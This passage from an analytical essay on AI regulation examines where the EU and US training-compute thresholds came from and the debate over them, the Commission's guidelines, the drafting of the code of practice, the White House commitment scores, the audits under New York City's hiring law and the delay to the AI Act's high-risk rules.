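Here $P$ is the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts as it learns, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

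$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is well above the EU threshold and about a third of the US one. Meta's Llama 3 405B is almost this size. Austria's regulator puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved (their utilisation). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chips, training the model in the example would take 16,000 chips about 53 days. A company has to plan a training run of that size in advance, so it will know before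 it starts whether the model will exceed the threshold.

The two thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Training compute at the frontier has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would grow tenfold in only about 20 months.

### Where the numbers came from

The AI Act originally focused on how people use AI systems. According to CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT emerged while lawmakers were still working on the text. This prompted lawmakers to add separate rules for these models, using training compute as a convenient way to identify them.

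It is less clear why they chose 10²⁵. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), that the number was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. Even these experts working for the Commission were unsure, which suggests that the reasoning was not well documented.

The American threshold has a more obvious possible source. In July 2023, three months before Biden's order, Markus Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ in a paper on regulating frontier AI. But they offered it as an example and had no measurements showing that models become dangerous at that point. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained, apparently correctly, that no government had justified its choice of number.

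Much of the academic case for thresholds came after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through chips, appeared about two months after the agreement.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) still called the literature on compute thresholds "relatively scarce", although governments on both sides of the Atlantic were already relying on them. Researchers had proposed the thresholds before lawmakers adopted them, but most of the detailed argument about whether they were a good idea came afterwards.

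### The argument over an imperfect proxy

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly because regulators can use them early and cheaply. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. A cloud company could check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Thresholds also spare small firms, since large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk. Model evaluations are a better guide, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. They therefore want regulators to use the threshold to choose which models to examine, and then use the examination to decide which safeguards those models need.

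Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". She pointed out that small models increasingly outperform large ones, as Aya 23 8B easily does BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on much more text can use more compute than a large one. The Commission's guidelines put the compute for a model with 600 million parameters at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and for one with 3.8 billion at 7.5 × 10²². Hooker's comparison therefore doesn't show that models trained with less compute outperform those trained with more, although both sides agree that better data and methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability.

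Her objection about improvements made outside the main training run is stronger. Heim and Koessler accept that such improvements can match the effect of 5 to 20 times as much training compute, usually for about 1% of the training cost. On those figures, a model trained with half the EU threshold could perform like an unimproved model at 2.5 to 10 times the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a similar problem with models that use more computation on each answer after release. Counting that computation too would make a model's legal status depend on how people use it. However, the paper notes that an older model given 100,000 times as much computation might be unable to make good use of most of it.

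The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hooker mostly criticizes using compute as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler don't defend that use. If crossing the threshold leads only to notification and testing, including a harmless model wastes some money, while missing a dangerous one could be much worse. The AI Act partly accounts for both errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

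Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that changes with each year's models, and adding other measures of performance. That would probably track models' abilities better, but a company starting to train a model in March could not know what the threshold would be in December. In its guidelines, the Commission called compute an imperfect proxy, but gave ease of use as a reason for relying on it and said that conditions should be "simple to check". In Cash and colleagues' terms, compute was the more salient measure, because officials could use it to settle a question they had to answer at a time when they could answer it.

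Companies also used this research. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned Hooker's essay into a primer for policymakers, recommending dynamic thresholds and other ways to choose models for scrutiny. Cohere develops AI models and has an interest in how governments regulate them, so its use of her work was strategic, whether or not she was right.

### What the Commission's experts changed

The JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. They produced six studies, which the European Commission (2025) says informed its July 2025 guidelines. Heim co-wrote the one on compute, and the study's advice can be compared with what the Commission did.

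| Question | Advice from Erben and colleagues | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Where to draw the systemic-risk line | Raise it to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year | Keep 10²⁵ |
| What to count | All compute that directly updates the model's parameters, with specific exclusions | All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exclusions |
| How to estimate it | Report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate | Use any method accurate to within 30% |
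| When to notify | When the company commits the compute, and again after training | Within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line |

The Commission agreed with the experts most on what to count and least on where to set the threshold, which matters most. It could not have changed the 10²⁵ threshold in the guidelines, because they only interpret the Act, but it can do so through a separate legal measure called a delegated act.

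Heim also changed his advice on counting compute in response to new evidence. In 2024, he and Koessler wanted to leave out the compute used for fine-tuning, partly because the amount was so small. A year later, he and his new co-authors wanted to include it. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on work after the main training run. The Commission may have been following the Act rather than Heim's new advice, since a recital already said that fine-tuning should count.

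The Commission did change a second threshold, which determines whether a model counts as general-purpose and so whether its developer has even the basic duties, such as documentation. In its consultation document, hosted by Open Future (2025), the Commission said that the JRC was providing scientific evidence for the guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and raised it to 10²³ in the final guidelines.

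The Commission explained the change in a footnote. Several of the models it had used as examples fell below 10²³, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so it decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. Correcting the sample raised the threshold tenfold. This suggests that evidence influenced the decision, although the correction also involved a judgement about who should be regulated.

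The new threshold still fits the evidence only roughly. The Commission based it on eight models with about one billion parameters, because the Act treats a billion as a sign of generality. Only the largest, with 3.8 billion, is clearly below the threshold, and the smallest, with 600 million, is above it.

The Commission also set a compute threshold for deciding when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model in the earlier example. The Commission conceded that few modifications currently reach it. Another of the six JRC studies proposed judging modified models by how their behaviour changes. That would fit the risk better, because someone can strip an open model of its safeguards with very little compute, but it would be harder to check.

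### Pressure to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. On that forecast, raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues advised, would roughly halve the number of models covered but still leave at least four times as many as they wanted. This is a good argument for their other proposals to review the threshold twice a year or tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size.

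The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission (2024) said in a question-and-answer document that the threshold could be adjusted and that the JRC was studying the question. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

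Researchers and two powerful governments therefore wanted the Commission to update the number, though for different reasons. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold a priority. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. Nobody had properly justified the threshold in 2023, but it proved hard to change once it was law, partly because companies plan around a published number and changing it would make the law less predictable.

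The same internal note gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could delay any use of another JRC study. That study proposes considering how many people use a model, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A widely used model can affect society even if it took little compute to train, so this criterion would cover some of the cases that worry Hooker.

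### The safety chapter of the code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the writing and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

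One dispute was over which risks every developer must assess. The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyber attacks and weapons. The third left it off the compulsory list and put risks to fundamental rights among those that developers could consider. The final compulsory list covers weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. But the final text also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly reverses the third draft's change.

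The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides of this dispute. It covers harm to fundamental rights, but only where the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small models can discriminate too, which is a reason to leave discrimination off the list. No new study seems to have settled the matter between March and July. However, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested publicly that the third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Their protest more likely explains the partial reversal, though the public record does not prove it.

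The drafters also narrowed what outside experts would do. The third draft called for independent assessments of a model's systemic risks, including model evaluations. Judging the overall risk also means judging a company's security and safeguards, but the final text calls only for independent model evaluations. Developers can skip these evaluations if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early enough and still can't find a qualified tester.

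Two explanations fit this change. Companies had reason to resist outsiders judging their safety decisions, and they had good access to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers got dedicated workshops with the experts leading the work while other participants had far fewer chances to contribute. But there was also a shortage of testers. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that the field of external model evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent. The shortage could justify the exception for companies that find nobody qualified, but it does less to explain why the testers' job became narrower.

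The code also repeatedly calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods, so later research that produces a better test could in principle change what signatories have to do without a new law. Whether it does will depend on enforcement, since companies can disagree about what counts as state of the art. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to follow the Act.

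On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Later that month it asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 of them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests did not mean that any company had broken the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission was drawing on recommendations from a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel can also formally alert the Commission to a model, and the Commission may then designate it as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. This gives scientists an official way to influence the Commission's decisions about individual models.

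### Scoring the White House commitments

Policy evaluation can cover pledges as well as laws. In 2023, 15 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories, 16 by then, on how well their public disclosures showed they were keeping these commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The worst results were for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

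A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point, but its security may still be good. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep the details of their defences secret, though they could publish a summary or have an outsider confirm that the defences exist.

The wording of the commitments makes low scores even harder to interpret. The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than the industry's frontier in July 2023, so a company that never released such a model could score badly without breaking its word. The study also has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed their behavior. It provides better evidence that the public cannot check whether companies kept their promises than that companies broke them.

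There is no sign that the scores led anyone to rewrite the commitments. SB 53 requires some similar disclosures, but Wiener had added those requirements to the bill a month before the study appeared.

### Audits of New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test, because it imposes a legal duty and researchers can try to check whether employers meet it. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

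The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so a tool with a low ratio can remain legal.

Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Lara Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 in the law's first six months. In another 2024 study, by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

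These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers need an audit only if their tool plays a large enough part in hiring decisions, and they judge this themselves. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a problem Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

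The audits that do exist are hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also report problems with the data, the demographic categories and the impact ratios. They work for an audit company and would benefit from more demanding rules, but researchers who don't sell audits have similar concerns.

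The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 came closer to measuring compliance, because it examined the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The difference must come from how the two groups reviewed the companies or what they counted as a violation. The department had also relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer used.

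The Comptroller can recommend changes to a city law but cannot rewrite it. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), published in August, describes the law as imposing the same basic duties, with penalties starting at $500. Three years of fairly consistent evidence apparently had not changed what the law requires, although the audit may still lead the department to enforce it differently.

### The delay to the EU's high-risk rules

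The EU postponed some of the AI Act's rules before anyone could test whether they worked. The Act's strictest duties for AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, according to the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that lawmakers moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

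The evidence for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the rules were late and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce them. These were good reasons to expect confusion if the duties had started on time, but they were not evidence about whether the duties would reduce harm. Nobody could have measured that, because no company had yet had to follow them.

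The Commission originally proposed linking the starting dates to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines in case these took too long. Lawmakers instead made the deadlines the starting dates. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

In July 2025, more than 40 European business leaders also called for a two-year pause, covering both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers delayed only the high-risk duties, so lobbying alone probably doesn't explain the result. The difference fits the argument about readiness, since the code of practice was finished and the high-risk standards were not. However, the duties for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year, and suspending a rule that companies already follow is harder than postponing one that has never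 applied.
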